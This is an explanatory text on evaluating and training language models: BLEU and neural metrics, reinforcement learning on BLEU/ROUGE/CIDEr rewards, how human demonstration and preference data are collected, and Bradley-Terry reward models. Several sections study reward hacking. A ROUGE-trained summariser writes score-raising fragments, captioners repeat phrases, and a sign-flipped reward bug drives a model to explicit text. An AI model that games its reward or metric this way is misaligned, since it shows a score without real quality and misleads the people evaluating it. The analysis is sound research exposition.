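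BLEU's agreement with human ratings also depended on the quality of the references. Its system-level agreement was 0.151 lower in language pairs where people rated the reference translations poorly than in pairs where they ranked the references first. COMET-22's was only 0.043 lower. Small gains in BLEU are also hard to interpret. Lavie and colleagues estimate that two systems must differ by 3.0 points out of 100 for an 80% chance that human ratings confirm a significant difference. A gap of 0.87 points is enough for an 80% chance of passing BLEU's own significance test. A one-point gain can therefore be statistically significant even if readers wouldn't notice it.

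Newer work increasingly relies on prompted language models. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, 2026) reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters match human rankings of systems better than traditional neural metrics do. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists an October 2026 findings paper whose title describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators".

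WMT26 (2026) also had evaluation systems mark each error in a translation and label it minor or major. To turn the marks into a score out of 100, the organisers deduct 2.5 points for a minor error and 10 for a major one. Writing "ESA" for "NASA" would probably count as major and "the" for "a" as minor at most, whereas BLEU penalised the wrong article more.

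## Training a model to raise its BLEU or ROUGE score

Reinforcement learning on text is older than RLHF. From 2015, researchers had neural networks generate complete translations, summaries and captions, scored them with BLEU, ROUGE or a similar formula, and adjusted the networks to make high-scoring texts more likely. The last stage of RLHF follows the same steps but scores the texts with a reward model instead of a formula.

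### Why a word count has no gradient

Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which describes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, and moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work with BLEU because its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the score jumps. Suppose a model gives "resigned" a probability of 0.70 and "quit" 0.20, and always writes the more probable word. Raising "quit" to 0.21 changes neither the text nor its BLEU score. If "quit" overtakes "resigned", the text changes and the score jumps.

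The way round this is to raise the average score of all the texts the model might write, weighted by their probabilities. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, give an example with three candidate translations that score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.50. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, it is 0.83. The scores are fixed, but the average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so it has a gradient:

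$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log P(y) \,\big]$$

Here r(y) is the score of text y, P(y) is its probability, 𝔼 is the average over texts the model writes, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Only log P(y) needs differentiating, which ordinary training already does. The score is a multiplier, so it can come from any source. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) points out that the same formula works for BLEU and for human feedback.

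Computing this average exactly is infeasible because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word headlines. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, estimates the gradient from one or a few texts sampled from the model. These estimates are noisy, so researchers subtract a baseline, roughly the expected score, from each text's score. If the baseline is 0.3, a text that scores 0.5 becomes more probable and one that scores 0.2 becomes less probable. The simplest version applies the same difference to every word in a text, so it also reinforces the bad words in a good text.

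### MIXER and minimum risk training

Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge, because a model that starts by choosing words at random almost never writes anything worth rewarding. Their method, MIXER, starts with a model already trained by imitation and applies REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each text. It then extends REINFORCE to earlier words in steps until the whole text is covered.

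MIXER raised ROUGE-2 on news headlines from 13.01 to 16.22 and BLEU on German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73. These gains are weak evidence of better writing because the training optimised the same scores. Training on ROUGE-2 also lowered the headlines' BLEU score from 8.16 to 5.80, even though BLEU also measures overlap.

Shen and colleagues used a related method, minimum risk training. For each source sentence, it samples up to 100 candidate translations, adds the reference, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and shifts probability towards the candidates with the highest smoothed BLEU. On Chinese–English test sets, this raised BLEU by up to 7.20 points over imitation alone. Two evaluators compared the two systems' translations of 100 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the minimum risk system's translation for about 54% of the sentences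 and the imitation-trained system's for about 23%. The test was small, but the margin is too wide to attribute to chance.

### Higher scores without better ratings

Google's researchers tried the same idea on a much stronger system. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* describes GLEU, a score for single sentences that pools all n-grams of one to four words and takes the lower of precision and recall. GLEU avoids BLEU's zero scores but still favours shared wording. In the earlier committee example, candidate A, which drops the "not", matches 20 of the reference's 30 n-grams and gets a GLEU of 0.67, while candidate B, the fair paraphrase, matches 5 and gets 0.17.

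Training on a mixture of GLEU and the imitation loss raised the BLEU score of Google's English–French system, which combined eight models, from 40.35 to 41.16. Human ratings on a scale from 0 to 6 went from 4.46 to 4.44, while human translations received 4.82. The researchers said the ratings may not have improved because they had only 500 rated examples, because the gain in BLEU was small, or because BLEU may not match what readers value. The ratings are better evidence of a gain too small to notice than of harm from the training. Google left reinforcement learning out of its later experiments on production data.

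Adjusting the search for translations, a simpler change than reinforcement learning, could also produce part of the BLEU gain. On the development set, reinforcement learning raised a single model's BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 when the system searched only for the most probable translation. When the search also corrected for length and penalised skipped source words, reinforcement learning added only 0.8 points, from 31.4 to 32.2.

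Summarisation produced a much clearer failure. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model on CNN/DailyMail articles with ROUGE-L as the reward. They took their baseline, the score a sampled summary has to beat, from Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. It is the score of the summary the model writes by always taking the most probable word. Training makes the sampled summary more probable only if it scores higher than this baseline. Paulus and colleagues compared three ways of training the same model, and five people rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

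| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst ratings. Its summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix starts with two good sentences, then breaks down into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races" and ends with the one-word sentence "And". That summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.00, against 41.58 for the imitation-trained model's summary of the same article. The fragments help explain the higher score, because the reference contains both the phrase "Lewis Hamilton has" and the word "and", and ROUGE doesn't check whether sentences are complete.

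Adding the imitation loss back in penalizes such fragments, because people rarely write them. The mixed model's lead over imitation alone is small for a test of 100 articles, so it is safer to conclude that mixing prevented the damage than that it improved on imitation. RLHF's KL penalty has a similar effect. The paper's abstract reports the ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and then the better human ratings as if they belonged to one model, but the score is from the ROUGE-only model and the ratings are from the mixed one.

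### How training finds a score's errors

Rare texts with undeservedly high scores barely affect an evaluation, but training makes them more common because the algorithm uses only the score and cannot distinguish them from good texts.

Suppose that out of every 10,000 summaries a model writes, 9,899 are ordinary and score 0.4, 100 are good and score 0.5, and one is a string of fragments that scores 0.6. Suppose also, as a simplification, that each round of training doubles a summary's probability relative to summaries that score 0.1 lower.

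| Rounds of training | Ordinary | Good | Fragments | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.99% | 1.00% | 0.01% | 0.40 |
| 5 | 70% | 23% | 7% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 0.59 |

After five rounds, the model writes good summaries far more often, and the fragments are still a minor problem. After ten, it writes almost only fragments. The average score rises throughout, so it doesn't indicate when to stop. The same problem occurs with reward models, where it is called overoptimisation.

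Training a model on a score that agrees with human ratings can still make its writing worse. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) trained an image captioning model on SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the reference captions. Earlier work had found that SPICE was the only available score that correlated strongly with human ratings, but training on it produced long, repetitive captions. For a photograph of a fire engine, the model wrote "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street", mentioned three more buses and stopped in the middle of a phrase.

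Liu and colleagues concluded that a metric must give good captions high scores and must give high scores only to good captions. SPICE meets only the first condition, because it mostly ignores grammar. The usual correlation tests can't detect this failure, since they use captions from people and existing systems, none of which had learned to repeat themselves to raise their SPICE scores.

Developers can close individual loopholes once they find them. Rennie and colleagues trained a model on CIDEr, an overlap score for captions that gives rarer n-grams more weight. Their model produced trivial fragments such as "with a" until they counted the end-of-caption marker as a word. This change lowers the score of a caption that breaks off where no reference does. Comparing several scores can also reveal a problem. When they trained on METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts synonyms, METEOR rose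 from 24.1 to 25.9 while CIDEr fell from 90.9 to 80.5. Training on CIDEr raised all four scores they measured, which is more encouraging, though all four depend on the same references.

### Whether the reward taught the model anything

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether the reward was responsible for the gains. They trained a German–English system with a BLEU reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

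Their explanation is that training made the model more confident in words it already preferred. If a word has a probability of 0.9, the model samples it nine times in ten, and each time a constant reward pushes its probability up slightly. When the model samples a different word, the same reward pushes the first word's probability down nine times as hard. These pushes cancel out on average, but a model rarely meets the same context more than a few times in training, so the large downward push often never happens. In simulations, REINFORCE failed to make the correct word the most probable within 100,000 steps unless that word had started in second place. In the real system, when the model's top choice differed from the reference word, the reference word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

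If this held in general, RLHF would be unlikely to teach a model people's preferences either. Kiegeland and Kreutzer retested the idea and reached a different conclusion. They took a system trained on general translation data and adapted it to TED talks, using BLEU as the reward and never showing the model the references. A constant reward barely raised its BLEU score from 20.35, while a BLEU reward with a baseline raised it to 24.53 and minimum risk training raised it to 27.08. Ordinary fine-tuning on the references reached 29.38. When the system had already been trained on TED talks, even the best method gained only about half a point.

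The two results are compatible because a reward matters when the model still has something to learn from it, and Choshen and colleagues tested a system on the kind of data it had already seen. Kiegeland and Kreutzer measured success only in BLEU, so their experiment shows that the algorithm can learn from a reward, not that readers would prefer the translations. The limits Choshen and colleagues identified also offer some protection, because a policy can't exploit an error in the score if it never samples a text that the error affects.

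### Where overlap rewards worked

Shen and colleagues' result is the best evidence that a BLEU reward can improve translations for readers. Their starting system made errors that BLEU detects. In one example, it wrote "chinese" twice and left out the two Senate aides, while the retrained system got both right. Google's system was much better to begin with, so fewer of its errors may have been of this kind. The number of reference translations may also matter. Shen and colleagues' BLEU gains were only 1.42 points for English–French and 1.57 for English–German. They suggest that this was partly because those datasets had one reference per sentence, while the Chinese–English data had four.

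Captioning also had several references per image, and the captions were short. Liu and colleagues asked raters to judge captions for 492 images. The raters found 38% of the imitation-trained model's captions acceptable, and significantly more when the same model was trained on a weighted mix of BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr. Training on SPICE and CIDEr together raised the share by another 4 percentage points, even though the model scored lower on all four metrics in the mix. SPICE doesn't measure grammar, but CIDEr compensates for this, so a bad caption has to exploit flaws in both metrics to score well.

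Image captioning researchers continued to use overlap rewards. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, describes Rennie and colleagues' method as popular, and *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still uses a CIDEr reward. Summarisation researchers were more cautious. *Deep Communicating Agents for Abstractive Summarization* (2018) adopted the mixed objective, citing the loss of readability that Paulus and colleagues had found. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) kept the training method but changed the reward.

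*Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) later trained translation systems using BLEURT, a metric fitted to human ratings of translations, as the reward. On Japanese–English, BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75, which would normally suggest much worse translations. Yet across three language pairs, crowd workers found that translations from the BLEURT-trained systems left out less of the source's meaning, although the gains in overall accuracy were uneven. BLEURT also has errors, which *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) looked for using minimum risk training. Its title refers to sentences that score well whatever the reference translation is.

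## Collecting demonstrations and comparisons from people

BLEURT learned from existing ratings of translations. No such data exists for most chatbot requests, so developers have to hire people to write example responses and judge the model's responses.

### Choosing the prompts

An existing dataset is the cheapest source of prompts, and it lets researchers narrow the task. Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit posts over news articles because copying an article's first three sentences makes a strong news summary. They kept only forums that a general reader could follow. Within those, they kept only posts whose own summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so that length would have less influence on the labellers' choices.

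Prompts from users show what people want from a model. About 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. Only about 18% were for classification and question answering, which public datasets cover well. But customers send instructions only to a model that can follow them, and OpenAI didn't have one yet. Labellers therefore wrote the first prompts, inventing some freely and basing others on uses that customers had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT on these, and most of the later data came from prompts that customers sent to that version. The researchers removed personal information and took no more than about 200 prompts from any one organisation.

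### Writing demonstrations and training on them

To write a demonstration, a labeller must work out what the user wanted, and can skip the prompt if that is unclear. Ouyang and colleagues had applicants answer sensitive prompts and looked for an average mark of about 6 out of 7 on the answers. They also wanted applicants to agree with the researchers about 75% of the time on which texts were sensitive and which responses were better. The demonstrations were mostly short. Half of those for labeller-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

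Stiennon and colleagues used the Reddit authors' own summaries instead, which saved the cost of hiring writers but gave them less control over quality.

Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes through their demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first pass, but further passes improved people's ratings of the output, which is more evidence that the imitation loss is a poor measure of quality. For the model that went on to reinforcement learning, they made only two passes and mixed in 10% pretraining text. Labellers had written about 11,300 of the 12,700 training prompts, but some of those were variants the researchers made by changing the examples attached to a single instruction, so the demonstrations cover fewer distinct tasks than their number suggests.

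Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or creativity there may be no single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun note that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

### Choosing the responses

The fine-tuned model can now supply several responses to each prompt. Responses from the same model tend to be similar, which makes them hard to judge. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers and researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two varied samples from one trained policy, and about 85% of the time on the easiest, between a fine-tuned model's summary and the Reddit author's. Easy pairs give more reliable labels, but a reward model trained only on easy pairs may be unable to rank the similar responses that a policy produces during training. Stiennon and colleagues mixed several models'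 outputs with human-written summaries. They had no systematic plan for the mixture and suspected that a simpler one would have worked as well.

### Comparisons, ratings and rankings

An early version of the project by Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to rate each output from 1 to 10. A rating can in principle carry more information than a choice between outputs, but labellers used the scale differently. If one gives two summaries 5 and 6 and another gives them 8 and 9, they agree on which is better, but their scores conflict until somebody rescales them. Ratings also drifted during training because labellers adjusted to what the model was writing. And when most scores were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks by always answering 7.

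Asking which output is best avoids the problem of scale. In Ziegler and colleagues' tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores. But a plain comparison doesn't record how much better one response is, or whether both are bad. Stiennon and colleagues recovered some of this information by having labellers rate their confidence that one summary was better on a nine-point scale.

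A ranking yields more comparisons from the same reading. With K responses, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

which is 6 for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. If a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, the pairs are AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD, with the better response first. Ziegler and colleagues asked only for the best of four, which gives just AB, AC and AD. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses, so each labeller had to read and understand the prompt only once.

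The 36 pairs in a ranking of nine responses carry less information than 36 separate judgements, because most of them follow from the others. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries about as much information as 18.5 yes-or-no answers. A labeller who misreads the prompt may also get many of the pairs wrong at once. When Ouyang and colleagues treated the pairs as independent examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data, so they kept each prompt's pairs together in training.

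### When labellers rewarded copying

Ziegler and colleagues gave their labellers short instructions and about 100 worked examples. Under the instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. The instructions didn't mention copying. After training on 60,000 of the labellers' choices, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

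Labellers preferred the model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summary, for 97% of posts and 89% of articles. OpenAI's researchers disagreed, writing in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. They attributed the labellers' choices to a wish to work quickly, which labellers could do by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

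Some of the labellers' choices were defensible. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained only by imitation. The human-written news summaries were also weak, as *SummEval*'s experts later found. When Stiennon and colleagues repeated the comparison on news, their labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the article, and the researchers generally agreed with them. But simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts in the same project's human evaluations. The evidence that labellers rewarded the wrong thing is therefore strong for Reddit and much weaker for news.

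Ziegler and colleagues gathered labels continuously while the policy trained, so that the reward model would train on the policy's current output. This seemed to help with summaries. For about 65% of texts, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained only on judgements of the original model's output. It made no difference for continuing a story in a given style. Fast collection also made careless work harder to catch, because labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, and the reward model might already have trained on a poor labeller's answers by the time the checks identified that person.

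Continuous training could also go badly wrong while the researchers slept. In one case, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that labellers would rate as badly as possible. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that. The researchers later suggested giving labellers a way to stop a run.

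### Batches, training and close contact

Stiennon and colleagues instead collected comparisons in large batches and retrained their models between batches. This gave them time to check the labels before using them. They also paid labelers by the hour, which removed one reason to rush.

New labellers received paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style. Labellers wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the post, because ambiguities are easy to miss once the reader knows the story. The researchers answered questions in a chat room, discussed disagreements in video calls and dismissed the weakest labellers. To check whether the labellers' standards were changing,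 they included comparisons between a fixed model's summaries and the human-written ones in most batches, and found little drift.

Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues' paper on the earlier project gives conflicting figures for Reddit summaries. The main text gives 46% for agreement between researchers and labellers, but the appendix table gives 46% for pairs of labellers and only 38% for a researcher and a labeller. The table is probably right, because the main text's figure for a second task also matches the table's row for pairs of labellers.

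The two projects' percentages aren't directly comparable either, because random choice gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. The table below therefore shows, in brackets, where each figure falls between chance and perfect agreement.

| Reddit summaries | Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | Stiennon and colleagues, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Two labellers | 46% (28%) | 72% (44%) |
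| Researcher and labeller | 38% (17%) | 77% (54%) |
| Two researchers | 61% (48%) | 73% (46%) |

Researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both projects, so the task doesn't seem to have become much easier. Agreement between researchers and labellers rose sharply, which suggests that the training and close contact worked. The comparison is inexact because the summaries came from different models and the 77% covers only pairs written by one fine-tuned model. Stiennon and colleagues estimated 73% agreement across the whole training set. High agreement means only that labellers had learned to judge as the researchers did.

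Having several people judge each pair makes the labels more reliable, but the same budget then covers fewer pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they still collected only one label for most comparisons. Low-confidence labels were less useful for training the reward model than confident ones, but including them still improved it.

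### InstructGPT and the people behind it

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for a much wider range of tasks and used three sets of prompts:

| Use | Training prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | a written response |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | nothing |

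The rankings imply between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before ties are removed. The last set needed no human labels because the reward model scored the responses. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a separate group that hadn't taken the screening test. The test therefore doesn't seem to have raised agreement, though its main purpose was to find people who could recognise harmful content.

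With such varied tasks, labellers needed instructions for handling conflicts between goals. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also asked labellers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why the trained model sometimes hedged on simple questions.

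The model therefore learned preferences that the researchers had helped to shape, on requests from OpenAI's early customers. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as the stated preferences of a specific group, not any broader "human values". Of the 19 labellers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The separate group of labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labellers who had supplied the training data, so the model hadn't merely learned the habits of 40 individuals. But this is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer, because both groups came from the same hiring firms.

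Outsiders know less about the people who label data for current models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis that found developers of major models virtually stopped reporting labellers' backgrounds and training after 2022. Anthropic does say that it still uses workers hired through outside platforms to help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to a passage from the Claude Opus 4.8 system card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' policies. Anthropic adds that it only works with platforms that share its commitment to fair pay and safe working conditions.

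Some of this work now needs specialists. Labellers for the open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had to meet requirements such as a relevant degree, work experience or proficiency in a particular language. The dataset's paper says that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having the strongest models, and cites this as a sign that human judgements remain valuable.

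### What disagreement means

Suppose 60% of labels favour response A over response B. Every labeller might pick A 60% of the time, or 60% of labellers might always pick A while the rest always pick B. The pooled labels look the same in both cases, so the reward model learns the same mild preference for A. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because labellers would repeat their earlier choice only 52% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

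Few projects check whether labellers make the same choice when shown the same comparison again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one small test, on how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time, the rate expected if each person picked their favourite 80% of the time. People repeated their choice more often when they had called one response "much better" than when they had called it "slightly better" (73.9% against 58.6%), though the sample is too small to be sure of the gap. Because people sometimes disagree with themselves, some of the disagreement between labellers must be noise.

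Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels don't express a preference. One labeller rated the same exchange, a "Hello" with a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 for harm, and a reworded version of the same request 0. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person had rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 of them and had formed an opinion on the spot in 14. These are the worst cases from a dataset of ratings, and the researchers accept that comparisons between clearly better and worse responses probably reflect stable preferences.

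Labellers can also be consistent and still disagree because they understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Clearer instructions could fix that, but not disagreements that come from different values. For those, developers have to decide whose judgement counts or train models that can adapt to different groups. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that the mix of labellers, the treatment of disagreement and the rating scale can all change how the trained model behaves.

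The usual data can't show whether annotators disagree because their views differ or because someone made a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, points out that when three people split two to one, the dissenter may hold a different view or may have misread the post. Dropping such cases removes real differences of opinion along with the errors. For the benchmark in *Omni-Reward* (2025), three doctoral students labelled every item, and the researchers discarded 15% for conflicting preferences. That makes sense for a test that needs clear answers, but in training data it would hide the questions on which people differ.

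Removing inconsistent labellers can also change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues did so, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The scale may partly explain this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether the filtering produces a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labellers who often disagreed with the researchers didn't help, but their task was summarising, where differences in people's values matter less.

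### Labellers who use AI

A labeller can now ask a chatbot to write the demonstration. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of these, 100 had collected written answers from online workers, and 44 of those 100 had noticed workers using language models. The true rate may be higher, because the most common clues were a typical AI style and suspiciously fast work, and a careful worker can avoid both. Six of the 44 kept such answers in their data without marking them. If this happens with demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate another model, including its mistakes.

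Agreement checks may not catch labellers who secretly use chatbots to compare responses. *TaP* (2025) reports that human labellers agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and AI labellers more than 90%. Labellers who all consulted chatbots could therefore look unusually reliable. Whether developers should deliberately replace human labels with AI labels is a separate question that depends partly on cost.

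Some developers provide AI help openly. The labelling guidelines for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, cover the use of language models and web search. These tools could help a labeller check a fact, but a model's suggestions can also change the labeller's judgement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 people label the themes of quotations from community discussions, and showed some of them suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster. They adopted so many of the suggestions that the distribution of labels changed significantly, and the model scored better when evaluated against those labels.

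ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for preference data. Labellers see a reward model's ranking of the responses as initial guidance before giving their own. This saves effort, but if labellers follow the ranking as readily as Schroeder and colleagues' participants followed the suggestions they were shown, the next reward model will learn some of the old one's mistakes as if they were human preferences.

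## Training the reward model

The reward model learns from the labellers' comparisons to score responses that no labeller has seen.

### A language model with a different last layer

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which also reflects the tokens before it. In LLaMA 7B the list has 4,096 entries. The model's last layer converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the probabilities of the next token. To make a reward model, developers remove this layer and attach one that returns a single number:

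$$r(x, y) = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, h₁ to h_d are the entries of the hidden state at the response's last token, and w₁ to w_d are new weights that start at random values. Training adjusts these weights together with the rest of the model's parameters, as Liu, Shi and Sun describe.

Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. both started the reward model from a fine-tuned language model, which could already process the kind of text it would have to score. Stiennon et al. made the reward model the same size as the policy. Ouyang et al. used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save compute and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. The result also depends on the random starting weights and the order of the training data, so Stiennon et al. tried between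 3 and 10 random seeds and kept the best reward model.

Only the last token's hidden state can reflect the complete response, so developers read the score there and ignore the output at earlier tokens. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested what those earlier outputs contain. Standard reward models picked the better of two complete responses 84% to 94% of the time, depending on their size. When the score was read halfway through each response, their accuracy was only 48% to 60%, where chance is 50%. Adding loss terms that pull the earlier outputs towards the final score raised the halfway accuracy to 88.9% for the largest model, without reducing accuracy on complete responses. The first half of a response therefore often contains enough evidence to judge it, but standard training does not train the model to use that evidence at that point. Informative scores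 at every token can also help locate a mistake. In a list of Fibonacci numbers with "10" where "8" should be, the retrained model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the loss

Training needs a formula that turns two scores into a prediction of which response a labeller will choose. Most reward models use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the probability depends only on the difference between the scores:

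$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function σ converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that a labeller will choose the first. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. If response A scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the model predicts that a labeller will choose A 69% of the time.

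The loss comes from looking for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, the probability of all of them is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each comparison adds

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if the labeller chose A and −log 0.31 = 1.17 if the labeller chose B. Pretraining uses the same loss for next-token prediction, but here the model predicts which of two responses the labeller chose.

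The slope of the loss is 1 minus the probability the model gave the labeller's choice. If the labeller chooses A, the loss pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, it pushes them together with a strength of 0.69. When 69% of labellers choose A, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 0.8. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect.

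When labellers rank several responses, Ouyang and colleagues average this loss over all the pairs in the ranking. Keeping the pairs together also saves compute, because the reward model scores each response only once, even when nine responses form 36 pairs. Like Stiennon and colleagues, they made a single pass through the comparisons to avoid overfitting. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that this precaution is sometimes unnecessary, as eight of the 18 best reward models they trained had made two passes.

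### Why the scores need a zero point

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the loss. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 still differ by 0.8, so they give the same 69% prediction and the same 0.37 loss. The comparisons therefore determine the difference between two responses' scores but not the zero point of the scale.

Developers set the zero point of the reward scores themselves. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with the labellers' demonstrations. A positive score then roughly means that a response is better than the average human-written one.

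A single shift for the whole dataset is only a rough correction because it doesn't line up the scores for one prompt with those for another. The reward model might score every response to a hard question at around −3 and every response to a greeting at around 2, and no comparison would contradict this, since labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. Subtracting a baseline for each prompt during reinforcement learning removes most of this problem. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes another remedy, a penalty that pulls all scores towards zero, which was added because scores fluctuated a great deal during training.

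### What Bradley-Terry leaves out

Giving each response a single score forces the model's predicted preferences to be transitive. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time. Each preference implies a score gap of 0.8, and the gaps add up, so the model has to predict that A beats C 83% of the time. But labellers might prefer C to A, perhaps because each pair draws attention to a different quality, and then no set of scores fits all three results. If C also beats A 69% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same score.

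The formula also treats all labellers as one person with some randomness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that when labellers differ, training amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a response one point each time a voter ranks it above another. Suppose 55 labellers rank three responses A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45. A reward model trained on equal numbers of all three pairs would score B above A, although 55% of labellers prefer A. That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last, but B leads only because C is included. If the same labellers compared only A and B, A would score higher.

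The loss also ignores how strongly labellers prefer a response. If 99% of them prefer a response without a typing error, the scores will differ by 4.6, even if nobody cares much about the error. If half of them find an answer excellent and half find it offensive, it may score the same as a bland one. Stiennon and colleagues left their labellers' confidence ratings out of the loss but used them to select the more reliable comparisons for validation.

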